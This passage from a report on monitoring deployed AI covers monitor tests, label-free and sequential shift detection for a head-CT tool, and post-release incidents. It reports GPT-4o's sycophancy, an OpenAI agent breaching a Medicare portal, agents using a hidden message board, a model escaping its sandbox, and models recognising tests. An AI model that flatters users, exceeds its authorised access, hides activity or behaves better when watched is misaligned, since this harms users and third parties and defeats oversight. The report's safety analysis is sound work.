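The results should show which actions each monitor missed, as well as how many. Two monitors that each catch 95% of the planted actions could together catch all of them or still only 95%, depending on how much their misses overlap. The planted actions should also go through every tier, including the human reviewers at the end, because a correct alert prevents nothing if the reviewer dismisses it.

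A useful check would be to see whether the monitors had flagged harms discovered in other ways, such as through customer complaints or security investigations. If they had missed most of those harms, good scores on planted actions would be weak evidence that the monitors catch real ones.

Monitoring written reasoning needs further evidence. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes an assurance case with two claims, first that the model has no dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and second that monitors can detect any dangerous capabilities that written reasoning makes possible. AISI's maths result makes the first claim harder to defend for Astra. Solving maths problems isn't dangerous, though, so developers would have to run the same kind of test on dangerous tasks.

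Comparisons between companies would require common tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers create standard monitorability tests and report the results when they release a model. OpenAI has published data and code from its own tests, though some of the tests rely on private data. It has also added results for several older models to those models' safety reports. Developers would need to repeat the tests for every new model, because an organisation that relied on Sol's results would have overestimated how well it could monitor Astra.

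## Can harmful change be detected without knowing the right answers?

Without the right answers, a monitor can detect a harmful change only by assuming something about how the change happened. Two hospitals could have identical scans and identical outputs from the haemorrhage tool, yet the tool could be right about 93% of patients at one and only 85% at the other, because more of the faint smears it didn't flag there are blood. A monitor given only scans and outputs would receive the same data from both hospitals, so it would have to raise an alarm at both or neither. Collecting more scans wouldn't help, because the hospitals differ only in the correct labels.

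Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. Someone who knows the full distributions of the old labelled data and the new inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases only if that knowledge, plus an assumption about the shift, leaves just one possible relation between inputs and correct answers, P(Y|X). So no single method works for every kind of shift.

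An example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose scans come in only two kinds, suspicious and clear, and the tool flags the suspicious ones. Last year, 100 of every 1,000 scans showed a haemorrhage, and the tool flagged 80 of them. It also flagged 45 of the other 900, for a total of 125. This year it flags 250 of every 1,000. The increase has at least two possible explanations, with different consequences.

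| Per 1,000 scans this year | Covariate shift: more scans look suspicious, but each kind is as likely as before to show a bleed | Label shift: more patients are bleeding, but their scans look the same as before |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 177 | 267 |
| Haemorrhages missed | 17 | 53 |
| False flags | 90 | 37 |
| Accuracy | 89.3% | 91.0% |

The tool misses three times as many bleeds under label shift, although its accuracy is slightly higher. Even thousands of unlabelled scans can't show which explanation is right, but a radiologist who carefully checked 50 flags could probably tell, because she would find about 32 correct under covariate shift and 43 under label shift.

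### What each method assumes

Some harmful changes are easy to see without labels. Suppose the tool is right about 95% of ordinary patients and 75% of patients who have recently had brain surgery. If 90% of patients are ordinary, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%. If the hospital opens a neurosurgery unit and the mix becomes 50/50, accuracy falls to 85%. Monitoring the inputs would reveal the change in mix. If accuracy within each group hasn't changed, the safety officer could calculate the decline without new labels.

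Now suppose the patients stay the same but the department starts counting thin traces of blood as haemorrhages. If accuracy on ordinary patients drops to 85% as a result, overall accuracy falls to 84%. This decline is slightly larger than the one after the neurosurgery unit opened, but the input monitor does not detect it because only P(Y|X) has changed.

Every method has a blind spot of this kind, which depends on what it assumes.

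| Method | What it needs from live use | Main assumption | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for changed inputs or outputs | Scans or outputs | Harmful changes alter the scans or outputs | A new reporting standard |
| Accuracy estimate from confidence | The tool's confidence scores | Low confidence goes with errors as often as it did before | Confident mistakes on unfamiliar patients |
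| Second model that predicts errors | Scans | The second model's false warnings don't become more common | Errors of a kind it never learned to predict |
| Sequential test of the error rate | Labels | The labelled cases represent the rest, and the labels are right | Errors among patients who never get a label |
| A few labels combined with predicted ones | Some labels and many scans | Same as for the sequential test | Same as for the sequential test |

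### Tests for changed inputs

A two-sample test compares a set of old cases with a set of new ones and estimates how likely a difference at least that large would be if both came from the same distribution. Images contain too many pixels to compare directly, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. Their best method used the probabilities that an image classifier assigned to its ten possible answers. For each answer, they compared the shares of old and new images whose probability fell below each possible value, and took the largest gap (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test). Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, they divided the usual 5% threshold by ten.

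The researchers simulated many kinds of change on two standard sets of small images. This method detected 47% of the changes with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of large changes but only 14% of small ones, and with 10,000 it still detected only 54% of the small ones. When the researchers removed some images of one class, which resembles a change in how common a disease is, the method detected the change 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. A small hospital could therefore wait a long time before the method detected such a change.

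The opposite problem is that many alarms are set off by harmless changes. In one experiment, a classifier learned to recognise objects from photographs of one side and then received photographs of the other side. The test correctly detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The researchers even found a significant but harmless difference between the official training and test images of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes leaned at different angles. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) similarly argues that tests on single input features can be too sensitive because they don't consider the model's performance.

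To find out whether a detected change was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues trained another classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, picked the images it was most confident were new, and checked the original model's answers on those. In their experiments, this separated harmful from harmless changes with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. For head CT, the safety officer could ask a senior radiologist to read the 30 scans from that month that look least like the old ones. This is a good way to investigate an alarm, but those scans aren't a fair sample, so she shouldn't use them to estimate the tool's overall accuracy.

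### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many AI tools report how confident they are, and a drop in confidence may indicate a drop in accuracy. Garg and colleagues used this idea to estimate accuracy without new labels. Suppose a hospital's tool was wrong on 70 of 1,000 labelled scans. The hospital finds the confidence level that exactly 70 of those scans fell below, say 0.8. These needn't be the same 70 scans the tool got wrong. If 150 of the next 1,000 unlabelled scans fall below 0.8, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

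This worked well on many image and text datasets. On new versions of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 to 6.5 points for four alternative methods. The estimates were much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories, such as dog breeds that were missing from the model's training data. The average error then ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, depending on the dataset.

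This is a serious weakness for medical use. Patients who have recently had brain surgery could be an unfamiliar subtype, and the hospital most needs a reliable estimate when such patients arrive. An error of 18 points could make a tool with 75% accuracy appear to have 93%. It is therefore reasonable to use the estimate to decide which tool to check first, but not to replace the check.

### Why repeated tests mislead

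Labels remove much of the need for these assumptions, but a monitor that uses them can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose the safety officer tests each week's results for a decline, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tool never changes and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%.

After a few such alarms, people may stop taking them seriously, and a hospital with a dozen tools would get about twelve times as many. If each weekly check uses all the data since launch, the results overlap, which lowers the 93% but leaves it well above 5%. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this with simulated data. They allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm and recalculated an ordinary statistical bound as new data arrived. The actual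 chance quickly rose above 10%.

The officer could divide her 5% among the 52 weeks, so that each test has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. But this makes real declines harder to detect and leaves none of the 5% for a second year. When the tests share data, the correction is also stricter than necessary, because it doesn't account for how similar their results are.

### How a betting process fixes this

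A better solution is to treat monitoring as a bet. Imagine a sceptic who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the tool's error rate is still at most 7%. After each labelled scan, her money changes as follows:

K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + λ(E_t − 0.07)).

K_t is her money after scan t, and E_t is 1 if the tool was wrong and 0 if it was right. She chooses the stake λ before she sees the result, and keeps it small enough that her money can't become negative. With λ = 1, each error multiplies her money by 1.93 and each correct output multiplies it by 0.93. If the error rate is 7%, the average multiplier is 0.07 × 1.93 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 1, so the game is fair. If the error rate is lower, she loses money on average.

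She raises an alarm when she reaches 20 units. To see how often this happens by luck, suppose she stops betting as soon as she gets there. She can't make a fair or losing game profitable by choosing when to stop, so after any number of scans her expected money is still at most 1. Since her money is never negative, and is at least 20 if she has reached 20,

1 ≥ expected money ≥ 20 × P(she has reached 20).

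The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%. Because this is true for any number of scans, it covers the whole life of the tool, however often the officer looks. The general result is Ville's inequality: for any such process that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average,

P(K_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the tool gets worse, the sceptic tends to win, provided her stake isn't too large. When the error rate rises from 7% to 15%, she needs roughly 80 labelled scans to reach 20 units with λ = 1. When it rises only to 9%, λ = 1 is too large and she tends to lose. With the best stake (about 0.3), she needs over 1,000 scans. If the hospital labels ten scans a week, the larger decline takes about two months to detect and the smaller one about two years. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows more generally that larger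 increases in errors are detected sooner on average. The officer doesn't know the size of the decline in advance, but she can split the starting money among several stakes and add up the winnings. The 5% limit still applies to the total.

### From bets to alarms

In practice, nobody knows that the original error rate was exactly 7%, because it comes from a limited test set. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore calculate an upper bound on the original error rate and a lower bound on the current one. One way to get the lower bound is to run a separate bet against every possible error rate and take the lowest rate that a sceptic hasn't yet beaten. The system raises an alarm when

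lower bound on current error rate > upper bound on original error rate + tolerance.

The tolerance is the decline the hospital is willing to accept. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee needs no assumption about the type of shift. Bounds based on betting require a steady error rate, so the researchers use a different bound when the rate drifts over time.

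They tested whether the method ignores harmless changes, using a model that reads handwritten digits and a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them didn't consistently harm the model. Moving them within the image did, although that would hardly bother a person. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently triggered an alarm. These results support judging a change by its effect on errors, since people's intuitions about which changes matter can be wrong.

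One weakness of the version for drifting data is that it tracks the average error rate since launch, so a long period of good performance can delay detection of a later rise in errors. Suppose the tool has a 7% error rate for a year, which then jumps to 15%, and the hospital tolerates an increase of 2 points. Even if the officer knew every correct answer, the average wouldn't pass 9% for another four months.

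Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any of the tests does, but this weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. At ten labelled scans a week, a hospital that wants at least two years between false alarms on average would need a δ of about 0.001, which makes each test slower to respond.

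### Newer methods with fewer labels or none

Labels are often the most expensive part of detecting harmful change, so researchers have tried to run sequential tests without them. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. Its predictions can be quite inaccurate as long as they rank risky cases above safe ones. The monitor tracks the share of new cases above a risk threshold and raises an alarm if this share rises too far. The guarantee against false alarms holds if cases that look risky but turn out fine don't become more common than they were in the original labelled data.

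The researchers created thousands of shifts in data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health by leaving certain groups out of the training data and adding them back later. Their monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and about 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which put the second model's predictions directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

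The monitor did worse on real changes. In the next experiment, the researchers trained models to predict income from each state's 2014 US census data, then applied each model to other states and later years. The monitor detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, although just 2% of its alarms were false. This test may be harsh, because the researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, however small. Still, a hospital couldn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that its tool was working properly. The second model also uses only the inputs, so its predictions wouldn't change if the definition of haemorrhage did.

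Another approach is to look for disagreement between models. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor that does this without access to the original training data once it is running, which is useful for a hospital whose vendor won't share that data. D3M's guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between independent runs, so it needs careful tuning.

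*WATCH* (2025) proposes adaptive monitoring with weighted-conformal martingales, which are in the same family as the betting process above. Podkopaev and Ramdas had criticised an earlier conformal-martingale monitor because it could raise an alarm at any departure from the original data, including harmless ones. An adaptive version would need to avoid alarms over harmless changes to be much use to a safety officer.

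The most promising recent method keeps a small number of real labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the labels of many cases, then use the real labels to correct its bias. Suppose that, judged by the second model's guesses, the haemorrhage tool is wrong on 10% of this month's unlabelled scans. On the scans with real labels, the guesses suggest an error rate of 8%, but the true rate is 12%. The guesses are therefore 4 points too optimistic, and the corrected estimate is

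10% + (12% − 8%) = 14%.

The correction works even if the second model is poor, although a poor model saves fewer labels. The hospital must assume that the labelled and unlabelled scans come from the same group of patients, and this assumption about sampling replaces the one about the shift.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for the test that used only labels, while a monitor with no labels never raised one. In another test, a language model began to receive harder questions. The error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with their method and 530 with the labels-only test. A better second model brought the average alarm forward to about step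 450.

This is a modest improvement. At ten labelled scans a week, a delay of 160 labels would be 16 weeks instead of 20. The experiments also generally allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many hospitals would find too high, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay. Still, the comparison suggests that a hospital should try to get a few good labels before it looks for ways to do without them.

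### Late and missing labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can handle labels that arrive late or in batches, but this delays the alarm. In the emergency department imagined earlier, where sensitivity fell from 84% to 75%, the tool misses about eight more bleeds a month. If labels take a month to arrive, at least those eight extra misses happen before the monitor can detect any sign of the drop.

Delayed labels can also bias the results. A surgeon may confirm a large bleed within hours, but the hospital may learn of a missed one only when the patient returns two weeks later, so this month's labels will make the tool look better than it is. The hospital could avoid this by waiting a fixed period, such as 30 days, before scoring any of a week's scans.

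Some cases never get a correct label. Suppose 100 patients have a haemorrhage, the tool flags 84 of them, and radiologists find 6 of the other 16. The hospital's records show 90 haemorrhages, so the tool's sensitivity appears to be 84/90, or 93%. If the radiologists come to rely on the tool and find only 2 of the 16, its apparent sensitivity rises to 98%, although the tool hasn't changed. No betting process can correct this, because the labels it receives are wrong.

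### When an intervention changes the label

A different problem arises when people act on a tool's predictions and change the outcome. Suppose an AI tool flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without extra care. Nurses respond to the flags and prevent half of these cases, so only 30 patients deteriorate. The share of flags that appear correct falls from 60% to 30%, and a monitor may raise an alarm because the flags and the extra care are working. If the developer retrains the tool on these records, the tool may learn that the warning signs are harmless and stop flagging the patients who most need help.

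This is largely not a problem for head CT, because treatment doesn't change whether there was blood on the original scan. It becomes one only if the hospital infers the label from what happened to the patient later.

The best remedy for head CT is probably a random audit. Each week, a radiologist who can't see the tool's output or the first report would read a few randomly chosen scans, including some that the tool called clear. This would provide labels that don't depend on the tool or on the overseer's habits. Reading ten scans at five minutes each would take less than an hour. But if one scan in ten shows a haemorrhage, each week's audit would include only about one, so the hospital would need many months to measure sensitivity well. It could audit more of the scans with uncertain outputs and adjust the calculation for the uneven sampling. Experts can also miss bleeds, so difficult cases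 may need a second reader or a follow-up scan.

A random audit isn't enough for a tool that predicts deterioration, because the hospital can't withhold care from flagged patients to learn what would have happened without it. The hospital can record who intervened and when, and ask clinicians to judge each patient's risk before they see the tool's prediction. It could also compare patients just above the tool's threshold with similar patients just below it. These methods provide less certain evidence than a label for a bleed visible on a scan, so after an alarm about such a tool, the hospital should investigate before retraining it.

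### Evidence from hospitals

There is much less evidence from hospitals than from benchmarks. The newest hospital evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who reported a mixed result in 2026 for their label-free head-CT monitor. That result concerns mistakes on individual scans and doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a gradual decline in the tool it monitors.

D3M's developers tested it on healthcare datasets in 2025 and found it effective at detecting deterioration, but recorded data can't show how a hospital would respond to an alarm. The earlier experiments that used the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays had a useful design because researchers knew when the patients had changed and could check the monitor against that date, though most declines have no such clear starting point.

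Naveed and colleagues cite a review of monitoring methods for healthcare AI that found little evidence or practical guidance on how to monitor performance. They also note that people measure drift in the data instead of performance when labels are unavailable. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious about this substitute, because many changes are harmless and many harmful ones leave the inputs unchanged. Rao and colleagues found a similar gap outside medicine, where practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

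### A study of whether alarms prevent harm

The most informative study would be a randomised trial. Every hospital in the trial would run the same monitor on its AI tools, but only half would see the alarms. Those hospitals would also get a plan for responding, such as auditing 50 recent flags within two days and restricting the tool if too many were wrong. The other half would continue their usual reviews. An independent safety board would see every alarm and intervene if a decline became dangerous.

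Every hospital would also audit the same share of its scans, chosen at random, using readers who didn't know whether the hospital received alarms. The main outcome should be harm to patients, such as haemorrhages that went untreated for too long, rather than the number of declines detected. The researchers should also count false alarms, staff hours, and patients who were worse off because a hospital suspended a useful tool. They could also compare monitors that use fewer labels by running them on the trial's recorded data and seeing which would have raised the alarm first.

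The trial would have to be large. If one tool in five has a harmful decline each year, a one-year trial of a single tool at 40 hospitals would have about eight declines, four in each group, which is far too few to measure an effect on patients. If each hospital monitored a dozen tools, there would be about 96 declines, although problems at the same hospital or with the same product wouldn't be independent. The researchers could measure detection more cheaply by planting declines in recorded data, but they couldn't ethically plant them in live care.

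If the alarms came quickly but patients were no better off, records of what staff did after each alarm would help explain why. The monitor might have detected declines too small to matter, or the staff might have failed to act on serious ones.

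## Does monitoring catch failures of general-purpose models after release?

AI companies have caught some serious failures of their models after release, but often only because users complained, and sometimes only after weeks. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, so outsiders can't tell how many failures have gone unnoticed.

General-purpose models are harder to monitor than the CT tool. Each head scan has a correct answer, even if the hospital learns it late. A model like the one behind ChatGPT writes code, summarises contracts and gives relationship advice. Many replies to the same request can be good, and people disagree about which is best, so there is no single error rate to track.

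General-purpose models also change often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. At ten audited cases a week, a monitor would collect only about a hundred labels per version. Much of what users experience also depends on components outside the model, such as the system prompt (standing instructions the company adds to conversations) and the servers that handle requests. A fault in any of these can make answers worse even if the model hasn't changed.

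### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them excessively. The model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions had generally looked good, as had an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because it trusted the positive results.

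OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also uses such ratings to judge A/B tests. Because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the training probably encouraged flattery, and flattery then improved the A/B test results. This is an example of Goodhart's law. OpenAI thinks other changes in the update may also have contributed to the flattery.

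The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem and about five to withdraw the new version fully.

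That is fast, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users had also complained widely that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI doesn't separate these complaints from its internal signals, so it's unclear whether it would have noticed the problem without the complaints. It has since committed to adding sycophancy tests and to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

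### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models, which made the models' answers worse in August 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began to send about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

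Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic struggled to distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August and deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The small share of affected requests would have made the decline hard to measure anyway. Suppose graders judge 10% of normal answers and 20% of misrouted ones to be bad. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall share of bad answers rises from 10% to just 10.08%. For a standard test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, the number of graded answers needed from each period is roughly

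n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

That comes to about 2.2 million answers from before the fault and another 2.2 million from after it. With 16% of requests misrouted, about 6,000 from each period would be enough. A company that compared the two kinds of server directly would need only about 200 answers from each. Recording which components handled each request could therefore help far more than grading more answers. But choosing what to compare is difficult, because a company that tries hundreds of comparisons will also get false alarms.

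Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and build better tools for investigating complaints.

### The same problem in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse for some users the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes. In one of them, on 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. Its tests had shown that this made the model slightly less capable but much faster, and the company judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Monitoring had measured this loss correctly, but the company had misjudged how much users would mind.

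The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

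The last change, made on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had tested it for weeks without seeing a problem. But a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction after four days.

Unlike in 2025, Anthropic could immediately rule out a fault in its underlying servers. But it still credited users' reports with allowing it to identify the problems. It promised to have more employees use the exact version customers use and to release risky changes gradually.

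### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was using an unreleased model in an internal test, so this wasn't strictly a failure after release. But the agent was acting on the live internet, and it harmed an organisation that wasn't using the model.

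Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent got the Medicare server to run instructions sent through a public page. It opened internal program files and retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

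| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | About 8 weeks |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | About 12 weeks |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | About 12 weeks |
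| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | About 13 weeks |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | About 14 weeks |

OpenAI found the breach only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had prompted it to search its old logs. It attributed the further delay in sending the email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian inquiry that OpenAI should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. The government is investigating why its own systems didn't detect the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s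 Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

Earlier detection wouldn't necessarily have prevented harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert that OpenAI received on 27 June about other suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The monitor had worked, but staff misjudged what it found and decided that the evaluation could continue.

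Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during these tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than the previous 12 weeks, though it is only one case.

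### When a model recognises a test

Slow detection would matter less if tests before release reliably predicted how a model behaves in use. They may not, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model might recognize a test from an invented company name or an implausibly easy chance to cheat. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the results will be too optimistic.

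Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by looking for mentions of testing in a model's written reasoning, so they can miss a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it. The result also comes from a single run, so it doesn't establish how often current models recognise tests.

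Even so, a rise of this size could hide a decline between versions. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it does in use. Then

misbehaviour in tests = misbehaviour in use × (1 − share of tests recognised).

Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises. If the old version misbehaves in 1% of real tasks and recognises 2% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.98% of tests. If the new version misbehaves in 1.2% of real tasks but recognises 20.6% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.95% of tests. The new version would look slightly safer in testing, although it misbehaves a fifth more often in use. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that treats a situation as unreal may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

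More realistic tests should reduce the problem of evaluation awareness. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI considers tests more useful when they reflect the environments and long timeframes of real use. Monitoring actual use also helps, because the model is less likely to treat it as a test. But evaluation awareness isn't needed to explain the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and both companies would have needed better tests even without it.

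### Can user reports, staged releases and sampling fill the gap?

User reports cost little and cover a far wider range of tasks than any test. Anthropic found its faults through them in both years, but they work best for failures that annoy people. Someone who enjoys flattery may not report it, and Services Australia couldn't report a breach it hadn't noticed.

Outside researchers can sometimes find failures that users can't. In September 2026, a team led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode. Outsiders rarely have such a record for private servers.

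A staged release gives a new version to a small group first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a failure can harm. The company can also randomly assign users to the old and new versions at the same time, which the hospital with the CT tool can't do. If the new version then gets many more complaints, a change in who is using the model can't be the reason.

OpenAI credits this approach with containing the problems of the long-running model that escaped its sandbox. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes the company as saying it could identify the problems and pause access because the deployment was "limited and monitored". But OpenAI had also released the sycophantic GPT-4o to a small group first, and Anthropic was already trying changes on small groups in 2025. Releasing to a small group first helps only if the company measures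 the right thing and waits long enough. A user's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, might take months to become visible.

Sampling real conversations could catch common problems quickly. A company that graded 1,000 random conversations a day could estimate a 10% rate of flattery to within about 2 percentage points, so a jump to 20% would be obvious on the first day. It would first have to define flattery and find graders, human or AI, that are not biased toward flattering answers.

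Finding rare failures like the Medicare breach requires a much larger search. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the inquiry that it had found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

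Reading users' conversations also intrudes on their privacy. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can see them, especially if the user hasn't reported a problem, and this slowed its investigation in 2025. The restriction still seems right, because people ask chatbots for deeply personal advice. One compromise is for an AI monitor to read a sample and give engineers only the totals, and for users to give permission before anyone reads the text. Engineers would then learn that something had changed but might struggle to find out why. Companies have much less reason to restrict access to their own test runs, which is where the Medicare breach happened.

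### The figures that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be time to detection, measured from the first affected request or action until someone at the company recognises the failure. It was about three days for the GPT-4o update, three to four weeks for Anthropic's routing error and up to eight weeks for the Medicare breach. Companies should report separately how long they took to fix the failure and how long they took to notify those affected. It is unclear, for example, whether the 48 hours in New South Wales started with the breach or with its discovery.

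Detection times are misleading by themselves because they exclude failures that nobody has found. A company that spotted obvious failures within a day and missed all the others would have a short average detection time. Companies should therefore also publish who noticed each failure first, how many people it affected, and whether staff had dismissed an earlier alert.

Planted faults would be a fairer measure. Anthropic could reintroduce its past faults into a private copy of its system, run its current monitors on the copy's answers, and publish how long the monitors took to raise an alarm. As with planted agent actions, someone other than the monitors' developers should add new faults.

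Searches of old logs could provide another measure of how well monitoring works. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI could publish the share of incidents in those logs that its monitors had flagged at the time. There would be good reason to rely on monitors if that share were high and they also found most planted faults within days, but not if users and outsiders kept finding most failures first.

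Companies have little incentive to publish figures that make them look bad, so regulators may have to require them. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI says it would welcome such a requirement. A rule limited to cybersecurity would cover the Medicare breach but not the sycophantic update or Anthropic's faults.

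## Why overseers come to approve by habit

OpenAI's staff misjudged the alert about suspicious agents in June 2026, but they did investigate it. An overseer who has reviewed similar outputs every day for months might not. Psychologists have studied four causes in experiments: attention fades during a long watch, people stop watching automation that behaves consistently, they follow its advice over other evidence, and they overlook things that rarely appear. An overseer can also reasonably skip checks if her employer gives her little reason to do them.

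The right remedy depends on the cause. A break may restore a tired radiologist's attention, but it won't help much if she has learned that the tool is almost always right.

### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights missed more signs of German submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his "Clock Test", people watched a pointer move in steps and reported the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In later experiments with other tasks, accuracy usually stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes.

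Klein and Feltmate (2025) note in *The vigilance decrement*, their review of 75 years of this research, that urging people to be especially attentive made no difference. This suggests the problem isn't simply a lack of effort.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. An overseer might become worse at telling bad outputs from good ones, or she might notice just as much but want stronger evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory separates the two by calculating her sensitivity:

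d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

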